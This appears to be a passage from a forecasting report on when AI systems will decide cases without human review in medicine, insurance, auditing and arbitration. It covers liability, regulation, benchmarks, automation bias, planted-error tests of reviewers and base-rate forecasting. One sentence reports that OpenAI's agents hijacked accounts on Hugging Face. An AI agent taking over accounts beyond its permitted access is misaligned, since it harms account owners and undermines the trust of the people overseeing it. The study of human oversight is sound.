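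These exclusions would not directly affect most decisions in the four fields. A wrong diagnosis or audit opinion usually falls under professional liability insurance, which is a separate policy. The ISO wording also applies only to generative AI, so it may not exclude older software that reads images. But similar exclusions are reaching professional policies too, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

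Insurers worry about how many errors could happen at once, as well as the average cost of an error. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that AI can turn an isolated mistake into thousands of identical claims at once, and that insurers have little loss history with which to price this risk. Suppose people decide 100,000 cases a year and get 1% wrong, at $2,000 per error. They will make close to 1,000 errors every year, costing about $2 million. An AI might make almost no errors in most years but have a one-in-20 chance each year of a fault that spoils 20,000 cases. It would also average about 1,000 errors a year, but a year with the fault would cost $40 million. The cost model treats the two as equal, but a small firm that could pay $2 million every year might not survive a $40 million loss.

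Existing policies may not help much even without an exclusion. According to a Lloyd's market report that Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan discuss, it can be hard to tell whether a repeated AI error counts as one claim or many. For example, a firm might make 1,000 errors that cost $2,000 each, under a policy that pays up to $1 million per claim after the firm bears the first $50,000. The insurer would pay $1 million of the $2 million loss if the errors counted as one claim, but nothing if they counted as 1,000 claims, because each would be below $50,000.

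Some insurers sell AI cover. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts haven't worked out whether Doctronic would be responsible for mistakes in the way a prescribing doctor is. The policy shows that at least one insurer was willing to take the risk, but it is weak evidence of how large the risk is unless we know its premium and limits.

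The cost model shows why the premium would be informative. Saag's *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* compares Doctronic's $4 renewal with a $39 video visit with a clinician. Suppose those prices equal costs, and one renewal in 100,000 leads to a $1 million injury whoever approves it. The AI would then remain cheaper until its injuries cost $4.5 million each, with the clinician's still at $1 million. At a rate of one in 10,000, that limit drops to $1.35 million. Utah's reviews of 250 and 1,000 cases are far too small to distinguish those rates, so an insurer has to guess which is closer to the truth.

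Some malpractice insurers are introducing policy riders or special cover for practices that rely heavily on AI, according to Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025). At Lloyd's of London, insurers sell a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, for losses from chatbot errors. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that it pays if the chatbot performs significantly worse than expected, so the buyer and insurer need to agree beforehand on how well the chatbot works. If insurers required a similar agreement for claims or medical AI, companies would have a financial reason to measure their error rates, which few now publish.

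The price of cover can also rise for reasons unrelated to these fields. In Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026), Michelle Worrall of the cyber insurance firm Resilience says many insurers "really tapped their brakes" after OpenAI's agents hijacked accounts on the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Europe's rules on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the outcome and ask for a human to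 intervene. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data, which usually require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A European car insurer could therefore let software refuse a hail claim (delegation level 4) if the contract exception in Article 22 applied and the customer could reach a person afterward. Article 22 protects individuals, so it barely affects audits or disputes between companies.

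The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and adding a human signature may not be enough to avoid those restrictions. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and the court held that producing her credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An insurer whose doctors almost always follow an AI's recommendation could face the same argument.

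Britain has since loosened its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows automated decisions more freely unless they use sensitive data such as health records. But the Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so regulators and courts in both places will have to judge how carefully the reviewers worked.

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban delegation in the four fields either. It requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The high-risk uses listed in its Annex III include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and AI that helps courts or out-of-court dispute bodies interpret facts and law. Claims handling and auditing aren't on the list. Medical software has come under the Act mainly through a separate route for products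 that EU safety law already regulates.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Annex III rules were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products were postponed from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment postponing the rules was mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

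The delay could speed up some launches, because the Act's 2024 text exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start in December 2027. A system loses the exemption if its maker later changes the design significantly.

### Does liability block AI or eventually require it?

Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that malpractice law would hold medical AI back. The law favors doctors who give standard care, so a doctor takes a risk by following an AI that recommends something else. The safe course is to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. Gerke still called that the safest use in an October 2025 interview with Medical Economics, but added that jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice.

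Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau expected the opposite, also in 2019. They argued that once AI diagnoses better than doctors, a hospital that doesn't use it will look negligent. Hospitals would then rely on AI so heavily that too few doctors would be able to notice its mistakes. To prevent this, they proposed changing the standard of care to require meaningful human participation.

Courts have occasionally required a new technology before a profession adopted it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court held eye doctors liable for not giving a 32-year-old a simple glaucoma test that the profession didn't routinely give to people under 40. But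 such rulings are rare in medicine, where courts have usually let professional custom set the standard. *Helling* also concerned a cheap and harmless test, so it gives less support for requiring AI that sends many healthy people for further examination.

The juror experiments count against the simplest version of the first view, since people did not punish doctors for following AI. They only partly support the second view. They show a penalty for overruling an AI that the hospital already uses, but they don't show that a court would fault a hospital for having no AI.

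The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a duty to use AI can still leave the decision to a person. A court could require a radiologist to consult AI and still require her to read the scan. That would keep the hospital at delegation level 2 and make each case cost more. In practice, though, she would defer to the AI more, for fear of being blamed for overruling it. Liability probably speeds up the use of AI, and deference to it, while slowing the formal step to level 3.

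That step becomes easier when someone agrees in advance to bear the loss. Mortgage lenders trusted Freddie Mac's software because Freddie Mac bought the loans the software accepted. An AI developer could similarly take on liability for its system's decisions in a hospital, which would reduce the hospital's $L_{AI}$ in the cost model. Utah's draft would require developers of the most autonomous systems to take on this liability. Some would probably withdraw or charge much more, but a hospital considering delegation would know that patients could also sue the developer.

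## Which signs come before AI is allowed to decide?

About five years before most of its loans went through its software, Freddie Mac promised to buy any loan the software accepted. Anyone watching for such a promise would have had plenty of warning. Forecasters could watch for many possible signs that AI will be allowed to decide, including test scores, legal waivers, billing codes and the terms of liability insurance, but few of these worked well as signs in past cases.

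### What makes a sign useful

A leading indicator is something measurable that tends to change before the event being forecast. Here the event is the move from delegation level 2 to level 3, when an AI's decisions start to take effect without a person examining each one.

A useful indicator moves before the event, and by a similar margin each time. If the lead time was one year in one field and thirty in another, the sign says little about the date. It should also rarely move when nothing follows. Let $h$ be the share of handovers that the sign preceded, and $f$ the share of stalled fields that showed the sign anyway. If a field had a 10% chance of reaching level 3 within three years, seeing the sign changes that chance to $P$, where

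$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{h}{f}$$

A sign that preceded 80% of handovers and appeared in 10% of stalled fields raises the chance of a handover from 10% to 47%. If it appeared in 40% of stalled fields, the chance rises only to 18%.

Software has taken over too few kinds of decision for a statistical test of the signs. The six cases are routine credit decisions, mortgage approvals, most health claims, German payment orders, diabetic eye screening in some clinics and, apparently, most Medicare approvals in Oklahoma's part of the WISeR pilot. Some of them left almost no record of what came before. Even a sign that preceded all six could have a true hit rate as low as 61%, since a sign with that rate would precede all six about 5% of the time ($0.61^6 \approx 0.05$). Signs that fit are also easy to find once the outcome is known. The ratings in the table at the end are therefore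 judgments.

### GDPval and other tests of professional work

OpenAI built GDPval to compare AI with professionals on ordinary office work. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, including accountants and auditors, lawyers and nurse practitioners, but not physicians, arbitrators or claims adjusters. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours, according to *GDPval* (2026). Graders from the same occupation compare a person's finished work with an AI's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good.

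In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons on 220 tasks, according to Gizmodo. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that OpenAI's own models had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Those 220 tasks include only five per occupation, so one task can move a model's score for auditors by up to 20 percentage points. The format of the work also affects scores. *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), from The Decoder, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons on PDF files but 14% on plain text. Some of its success may therefore have come from layout, which matters little in an arbitration award.

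GDPval also became harder to track during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement from July, lists GDPval-AA, a variant that ranks models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. By the usual Elo formula, the newer model would win about 81% of their contests, but neither score compares a model with a human professional. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

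Scores on other tests are no easier to turn into a forecast date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional workflows in 55 fields, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 18.1%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November on which the best model scores 12%. The benchmark covers finance and law but deliberately excludes insurance. A forecaster who expects delegation once AI reaches some threshold has to specify the test, and that choice could move the forecast by years.

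These scores don't measure how bad the failures are. A model that loses 17% of its comparisons might lose them because of clumsy wording or because of a wrong number that costs a client $400,000. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how often the model makes errors and how much harm each one does, and a win rate measures neither.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability in units of human time. It pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write that curve is

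$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $H$ is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time) and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

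A 50% horizon is longer than the horizon at the success rate someone would want before delegating decisions. If $b$ is 1 and $H$ is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is 10 hours and the 99% horizon is about 24 minutes. Utah requires Legion's prescription software to agree with physicians more than 98% of the time, so a regulator cares about the horizon at high success rates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, so the 24 minutes only illustrates how fast a horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises.

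Time horizons grew quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the benchmark had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), introduced a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

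The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and included the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

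For the four fields, the larger problem is the kind of task METR uses. Its tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check, and the people who set the human times started with little background on them, whereas an auditor in her fifth year with a client knows which of its managers tends to be optimistic. The November update included some work that calls for judgment, and the models did worse at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Deciding whether a customer could use a software license without the support contract is closer to those tasks than to fixing a bug.

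Tests on real work give similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google measured when their own staff used AI. The extrapolated horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete with 80% success, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The true gap may be much smaller, because some of the tasks that staff try may be impossible for anyone. If more than a fifth are, no model can reach 80% success at any length.

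METR's data offer one clue about how delegation might start. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and among tasks near that length, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An organization that could tell beforehand which cases an AI would reliably get right could safely delegate those long before the AI's average success rate was high enough to delegate them all. Freddie Mac did roughly this when its software accepted some loans and sent the others to an underwriter.

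### A capable machine that nobody uses to decide

A good test score is weak evidence of when AI will be widely used, even if regulators soon approve it. The eye-screening software won FDA authorization by April 2018, soon after passing its trial. Five years later it was still doing a tiny share of diabetic eye exams, mainly because clinics had little financial reason to buy it.

In the 2017 legal contest, software correctly predicted about 87% of the ombudsman's rulings, while commercial lawyers managed under 70%. That result did not mean AI would soon be judging cases. The first major arbitration provider to offer an AI arbitrator did so eight years later, and a person still signs every award. The contest tested prediction, which no court or arbitrator had asked software to take over.

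In the formula, test scores have a high $h$, because most fields that handed over decisions had capable software first. They also have a high $f$, since computers that read heart tracings nearly as well as cardiologists in 1991 still need a doctor's confirmation. If $h$ is 100% and $f$ is 80%, a good score raises a 10% chance to only 12%. A bad score is more informative. For example, the older mammogram software never read images well enough to work alone and was never allowed to.

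### Handing over the task or working alongside

Usage data measure behavior more directly. The AI developer Anthropic publishes an Economic Index that sorts conversations with its model Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the two work on it together. Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation rose slightly in February 2026, both in its app and among businesses that use Claude through its programming interface. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, augmentation in the app went from 52% in November to 53%, and automation fell sharply among the businesses. The site attributes that fall to a change in how the index classifies workflows, so the fall isn't good evidence that businesses took work back.

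The index doesn't record what happens after the conversation, so a flat or rising augmentation share doesn't necessarily mean that people are still making the decisions. A lawyer who has Claude write an entire memo and then rejects its conclusion counts as automating, although she made the decision. An adjuster who discusses a claim with Claude for ten minutes and pays whatever figure Claude suggests counts as augmenting. The index also leaves out systems that insurers run on models other than Claude.

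Users' estimates of what AI can do reflect both experience and hope. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June 2026 report and linked their answers to their recent sessions. Roughly half said that AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks, and 35% expected it to handle most or nearly all of their work within a year, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). People who answer a survey from the company whose product they use are more likely than most to be enthusiasts. They were also describing what AI can do, and few of them decide what their employer, insurer or regulator allows. In January, Anthropic had found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, much as in METR's tests.

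Surveys of companies, like the survey of health insurers and the sales figures for ECG machines described earlier, measure the use of AI but not its authority to make decisions.

### Waivers, signatures and money

Legal waivers and pilots have been the best predictors of permission, partly because a waiver is the first stage of permission. Freddie Mac ran its pilot in 1994 and let the software approve loans in 1995. Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, with a published schedule for loosening physicians' review, but Doctronic was still in its first phase ten months later. News of a pilot is much weaker evidence than a signed agreement, as the story of Estonia's robot judge shows.

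The share of cases that a person must review is a good measure of progress once a pilot is running. Freddie Mac's 1995 software would have sent 55% of one set of loans to an underwriter, and its 2000 version would have sent under 13% of the same loans. Lenders' use of the software grew over those years. But the share can also fall because the software doesn't work yet. Innovaccer told Medicare that it would approve every WISeR request until its software was finished, which eliminated the required review.

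Rules about who must sign a decision are most useful as a warning that delegation to AI will stop. The American Arbitration Association's platform had withdrawn binding AI decisions in California by July 2026, while the state's ban was still a bill. An unchanged rule is much weaker evidence that delegation hasn't begun, because no signature rule had to change before Cigna's doctors reportedly began signing denials in bulk.

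Billing codes tend to come after AI is allowed to decide. The code for autonomous eye exams took effect 33 months after the FDA's authorization, and wide use still hasn't followed. Medicare's extra payment for computer-aided mammography did spread the software, but the software only ever marked spots for a radiologist. Payment seems to be a better sign that AI will be bought than that it will be allowed to decide.

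Insurance terms should be among the best signs, because an insurer that accepts the risk has its own money at stake. Freddie Mac's promise to buy accepted loans was a sign of this kind. The evidence since then is thin. Doctronic bought malpractice cover for its AI before the AI had renewed any prescription alone, so the policy will count as a correct early sign only if the pilot reaches its second phase. New exclusions for AI suggest that some insurers don't want the risk, but the filings don't show how many policies contain them. A published premium for AI decisions would be much stronger evidence than either.

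Staffing pressure clearly predicted adoption in one case. When refinancing surged in 1998, mortgage lenders faced hiring large numbers of underwriters, and their use of underwriting software jumped within the year. Cervical screening laboratories have also struggled to find staff, but Dutch laboratories make little use of computer assistance because a virus test eliminated most of the work. Employment figures are less useful than shortages as a sign, because companies usually cut staff after the software has taken over.

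### Two reasons for a falling override rate

A falling override rate does not by itself show that AI is ready to decide without human review. Reviewers may change fewer recommendations each year because the AI has improved or because they have stopped checking them.

Let $q$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong and $d$ the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. If reviewers never change a correct recommendation, the override rate is $qd$. Suppose an insurer's rate falls from 8% to 4%:

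| | Recommendations that are wrong ($q$) | Errors that reviewers catch ($d$) | Override rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10% | 80% | 8% | 20 |
| This year, if the AI improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 10 |
| This year, if reviewers stopped looking | 10% | 40% | 4% | 60 |

The insurer would report the same figure in both of this year's cases, though one is six times worse for customers. The rate of agreement with experts in live use has the same defect, because it is 100% minus the override rate. Agreement was also a poor sign of success in the mortgage industry, where the programs that agreed best with underwriters failed and the software that succeeded approved a substantially different set of loans than underwriters did.

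Other things can also change the override rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels that were presented as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. An insurer could therefore lower its override rate by making adjusters fill in a form each time they disagree. Fear of blame also discourages overrides, since mock jurors were harder on radiologists who overruled an AI that turned out to be right.

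### How far people over-trust a machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of over-trusting a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Nearly all the experiments below test errors of commission.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

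| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, not reading with and without AI, so harder images could explain some of the gap. The AI was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would accept. If errors were rarer in real clinics, radiologists might be even less watchful and catch a smaller share of them than in the study.

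Other experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They were right to switch 29 times, and in the other 38 cases, about 7% of all assessments, they abandoned a correct answer. Time pressure didn't make such switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they became 4.8 points less accurate, and students became 9.6 points less accurate.

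Studies of automation bias get very different results depending on who takes part. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of the general public followed incorrect advice from a decision aid, against 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy at West Point. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks like those in their jobs. Many of the stronger results came from online workers who earn more by finishing quickly. A claims reviewer with 300 files and a daily target may be more like those workers than like a pathologist in a study.

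Judges seem less inclined to defer to software. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on courts that give judges a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. The estimates had at most a very modest effect on decisions, and one study found that their influence shrank over time. A court's override rate can therefore rise while its software stays the same. The bias is also not limited to advice from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made people less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

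Everyday practice falls between these results. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. The Swedish doctors described earlier overrode the software only about 5% of the time, which made it look reliable, but they left about 40% of its wrong atrial fibrillation diagnoses uncorrected.

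### Planting errors

An organization can separate the two reasons for a falling override rate by measuring $d$ directly. The insurer in the example could add 100 claims with known errors to the reviewers' queue, without telling them which, and stop any payment on those claims. If reviewers catch 80, then $q$ is 4% divided by 80%, or 5%, and the AI has improved. If they catch 40, then $q$ is 10% and only the reviewers have changed. A result of 40 has a margin of error of about 10 either way, so $q$ would lie between 8% and 13%, which is accurate enough to tell the two cases apart. At $40 of an adjuster's time per claim, the test would cost $4,000.

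Airport X-ray machines already test screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into images of ordinary bags and recording who notices. Hospitals could run a similar test by mixing old cases whose outcomes they know in with current ones, because planting wrong advice about patients awaiting treatment would be unsafe.

Planted errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that were planted. A reviewer who spots every duplicate bill may still miss a symptom that the AI misread. Reviewers who know about the test will probably look harder, which makes the measurement slightly less accurate but improves the review. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but it gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

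### The candidates compared

In the table, "lead time" means the time between the sign and the step to level 3, unless the cell gives a different definition. Each lead time is based on a handful of cases at most.

| Indicator | Apparent lead time | Hit | False alarm | Where the data are | Rating and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Under a year to more than 35 years | Eye-screening trial, then authorization in 2018 | 2017 legal contest; ECG programs in 1991 | Developers' announcements; METR; Epoch AI | Weak. Good scores are common in stalled fields, though poor ones are a useful warning |
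| Agreement with experts in live use | Unknown; probably months where a regulator sets a threshold | None yet; Utah's pilots are the first test | ECG programs that often matched cardiologists | Utah's AI office; almost nowhere else | Fair in Utah, weak elsewhere, because agreement may mean inattention |
| Share of cases a person must review | Moves with the event | Freddie Mac's software, 1995 to 2000 | Innovaccer approving everything | Pilot agreements; Medicare's WISeR rules | Good for tracking a handover, poor for predicting its start |
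| Legal waivers and pilots | About a year for Freddie Mac; over ten months so far for Doctronic | Freddie Mac's 1994 pilot | Estonia's robot judge, a pilot that never existed | State regulators' websites | Best for permission, but with short notice |
| Payment codes | None; the eye exam code came 33 months after permission | None | Medicare's extra payment for mammogram software | Medicare's fee schedules; the AMA's code list | Weak. They predict sales |
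| Insurance terms | Five years before majority use, in one case | Freddie Mac's promise to buy accepted loans | None clear; Doctronic's policy is undecided | State filings of policy wording; premiums are private | Promising but almost untested |
| Changes to who must sign | Months | California's arbitration bill, before the AI arbitrator's withdrawal | No rule changed before Cigna's bulk denials, so the sign missed them | Legislatures; professional regulators | Good at predicting a halt, poor at detecting nominal review |
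| Staffing | Months, before a jump in use | Mortgage refinancing in 1998 | Shortages in cervical screening laboratories | Government employment statistics; trade bodies | Fair. A shortage speeds up a handover that is already possible |
| Surveys and usage data | None visible | Credit scoring in the 1970s, at about the same time | ECG machines with built-in interpretation | NAIC; Anthropic's Economic Index | Weak. They count use and miss authority |
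| Override rate | Unknown | None documented | Swedish ECG readings, at about 5% | Utah's pilot results; insurers rarely publish it | Weak alone, because inattention also lowers it |
| Share of planted errors caught | Unknown | None; no organization in the four fields publishes it | None known | Research experiments only | Potentially the best guide to whether reviewers still decide, if anyone reported it |

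## How can past cases be turned into a forecast?

A leading indicator can only raise or lower a starting estimate. Suppose a sign is three times as likely to appear before a handover as in a field where no handover follows. After seeing it, a forecaster who began at 10% should move to 25%, and one who began at 40% should move to 67%. They still disagree after seeing the same evidence, so the starting estimate matters a great deal. The usual advice is to start from the base rate of a reference class, which is how often or how fast the event happened in a set of similar past cases.

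### The textbook that took eight years

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes leading a team in Israel in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but no school used the book.

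The expert knew the history but, like everyone else, had written down about two years. He had taken the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside at first and looking at what happened in similar cases. Kahneman says the outside view's accuracy here was "surely a fluke", and claims only that it usually gets a forecaster into the right range.

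He and Amos Tversky had worked out a procedure decades earlier. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains why plans run late even when delay costs the planner money. A building is finished on time only if nothing goes wrong with deliveries, labor or weather. If ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of occurring, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, but few people sense that the risk is that high.

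Their forecaster picks a reference class, finds its average, makes an intuitive guess about the new case, and then pulls the guess toward the average. The pull depends on how good such guesses are. In their example, an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies when similar novels average 4,000. If he can say which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, he gets 0.6 as a rough measure of his skill ($2 \times 0.8 - 1$), and the corrected forecast is

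$$4{,}000 + 0.6 \times (12{,}000 - 4{,}000) = 8{,}800$$

Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

### Railways, roads and a tram

The largest trial of forecasting from past cases was in transport planning. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies big construction projects, found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Honest technical errors should include both overestimates and underestimates and should shrink as methods improve, but these were mostly underestimates and hadn't shrunk in 70 years. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) blames optimism and deliberate underestimates by promoters who want their project approved.

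His remedy is to increase every budget by a percentage based on the record of similar projects. Consultants used this method in 2004 to check the budget for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had added 25% for risk to a base cost of £255 million, giving about £320 million. The record of past rail projects implied that they needed to add 57%, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget.

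Flyvbjerg's early evidence that the outside view corrects optimism came from experiments. New college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers, but those whom researchers first asked about entrance scores gave ratings 20% lower. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) later examined 107 real projects. The average British overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the government required the method, while American projects, whose planners mostly didn't use it, missed the same target for staying within budget. The 38% figure comes from an older government review, so the two British samples may differ. A bigger budget also reduces overruns automatically, so Park's result shows that forecasts improved, but not that building got cheaper.

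HS2, Britain's new high-speed railway, shows how the method can fail. Its planners used reference classes, but in May 2026 the government put the cost at £87.7–102.7 billion, against an earlier budget of £35–45 billion in 2019 prices. Budzier (2026), in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, argues that the base estimate was so low that adding any reasonable percentage could not have corrected it. His firm supplied the reference-class analysis, so it has an interest in blaming the base estimate, though four official reviews also faulted the early estimates. A forecast about AI has the same weakness if it starts from sales figures as though they measured decisions made by AI.

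### What the dated handovers give

For AI, the interval to measure is the time from when someone first lets a software decision take effect to when software decides half of the eligible cases. Only four past cases have usable dates, and even these are approximate. A past case that hasn't reached the halfway point is censored, so it contributes only the years it has been observed.

| Case | Permission | Half of eligible decisions | Years counted |
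|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit scoring | Late 1950s | End of the 1970s, counting large lenders | 20 |
| Mortgage approvals | 1995 | 2000, counting all loans put through the software | 5 |
| Diabetic eye exams | 2018 | Not by mid-2023, when the claims data end | 5 (censored) |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | October 2025 | Not yet | 1 (censored) |

The simplest estimate divides the number of events, $d$, by all the years that the cases spent waiting, and assumes that the yearly rate $r$ stays constant:

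$$r = \frac{d}{\sum t_i}, \qquad P(\text{event within } T \text{ years}) = 1 - e^{-rT}$$

Two events in 31 case-years give a rate of 0.065 a year, or a 28% chance within five years. This assumes a constant rate, which is crude because adoption rarely reaches half in its first year. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids that assumption by using the number of cases still under observation when each event happened. At year five, three cases were still under observation and one of them passed half adoption, so the estimated chance within five years is 33%.

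The agreement offers limited reassurance, because two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.008 to 0.23 a year, which implies a five-year chance between 4% and 69%. Adding Oklahoma's part of the WISeR pilot, where software apparently approved most requests within the first year, would raise the estimate from 28% to 37%.

The table also omits all machines that were never allowed to make decisions, such as the ECG computer, so it applies only to fields where machines already have permission to decide. Software for health claims did reach the halfway point, but its starting date is unclear.

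### The same calculation with enough cases

Because there are so few real cases, the arithmetic is easier to show with invented ones. Suppose forecasters had ten past handovers. Five reached the halfway point after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, a total of 30. The other five haven't reached it after 14 years each, a total of 70. Five events in 100 case-years give a rate of 0.05 a year, which implies a 22% chance of reaching the halfway point within five years.

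The next step is to adjust this base rate of 22% for the new case. Suppose the new field shows an indicator that is three times as likely to appear before such a shift as otherwise. A 22% chance is odds of 0.284 to 1. Multiplying the odds by three gives 0.852 to 1, which is a 46% chance.

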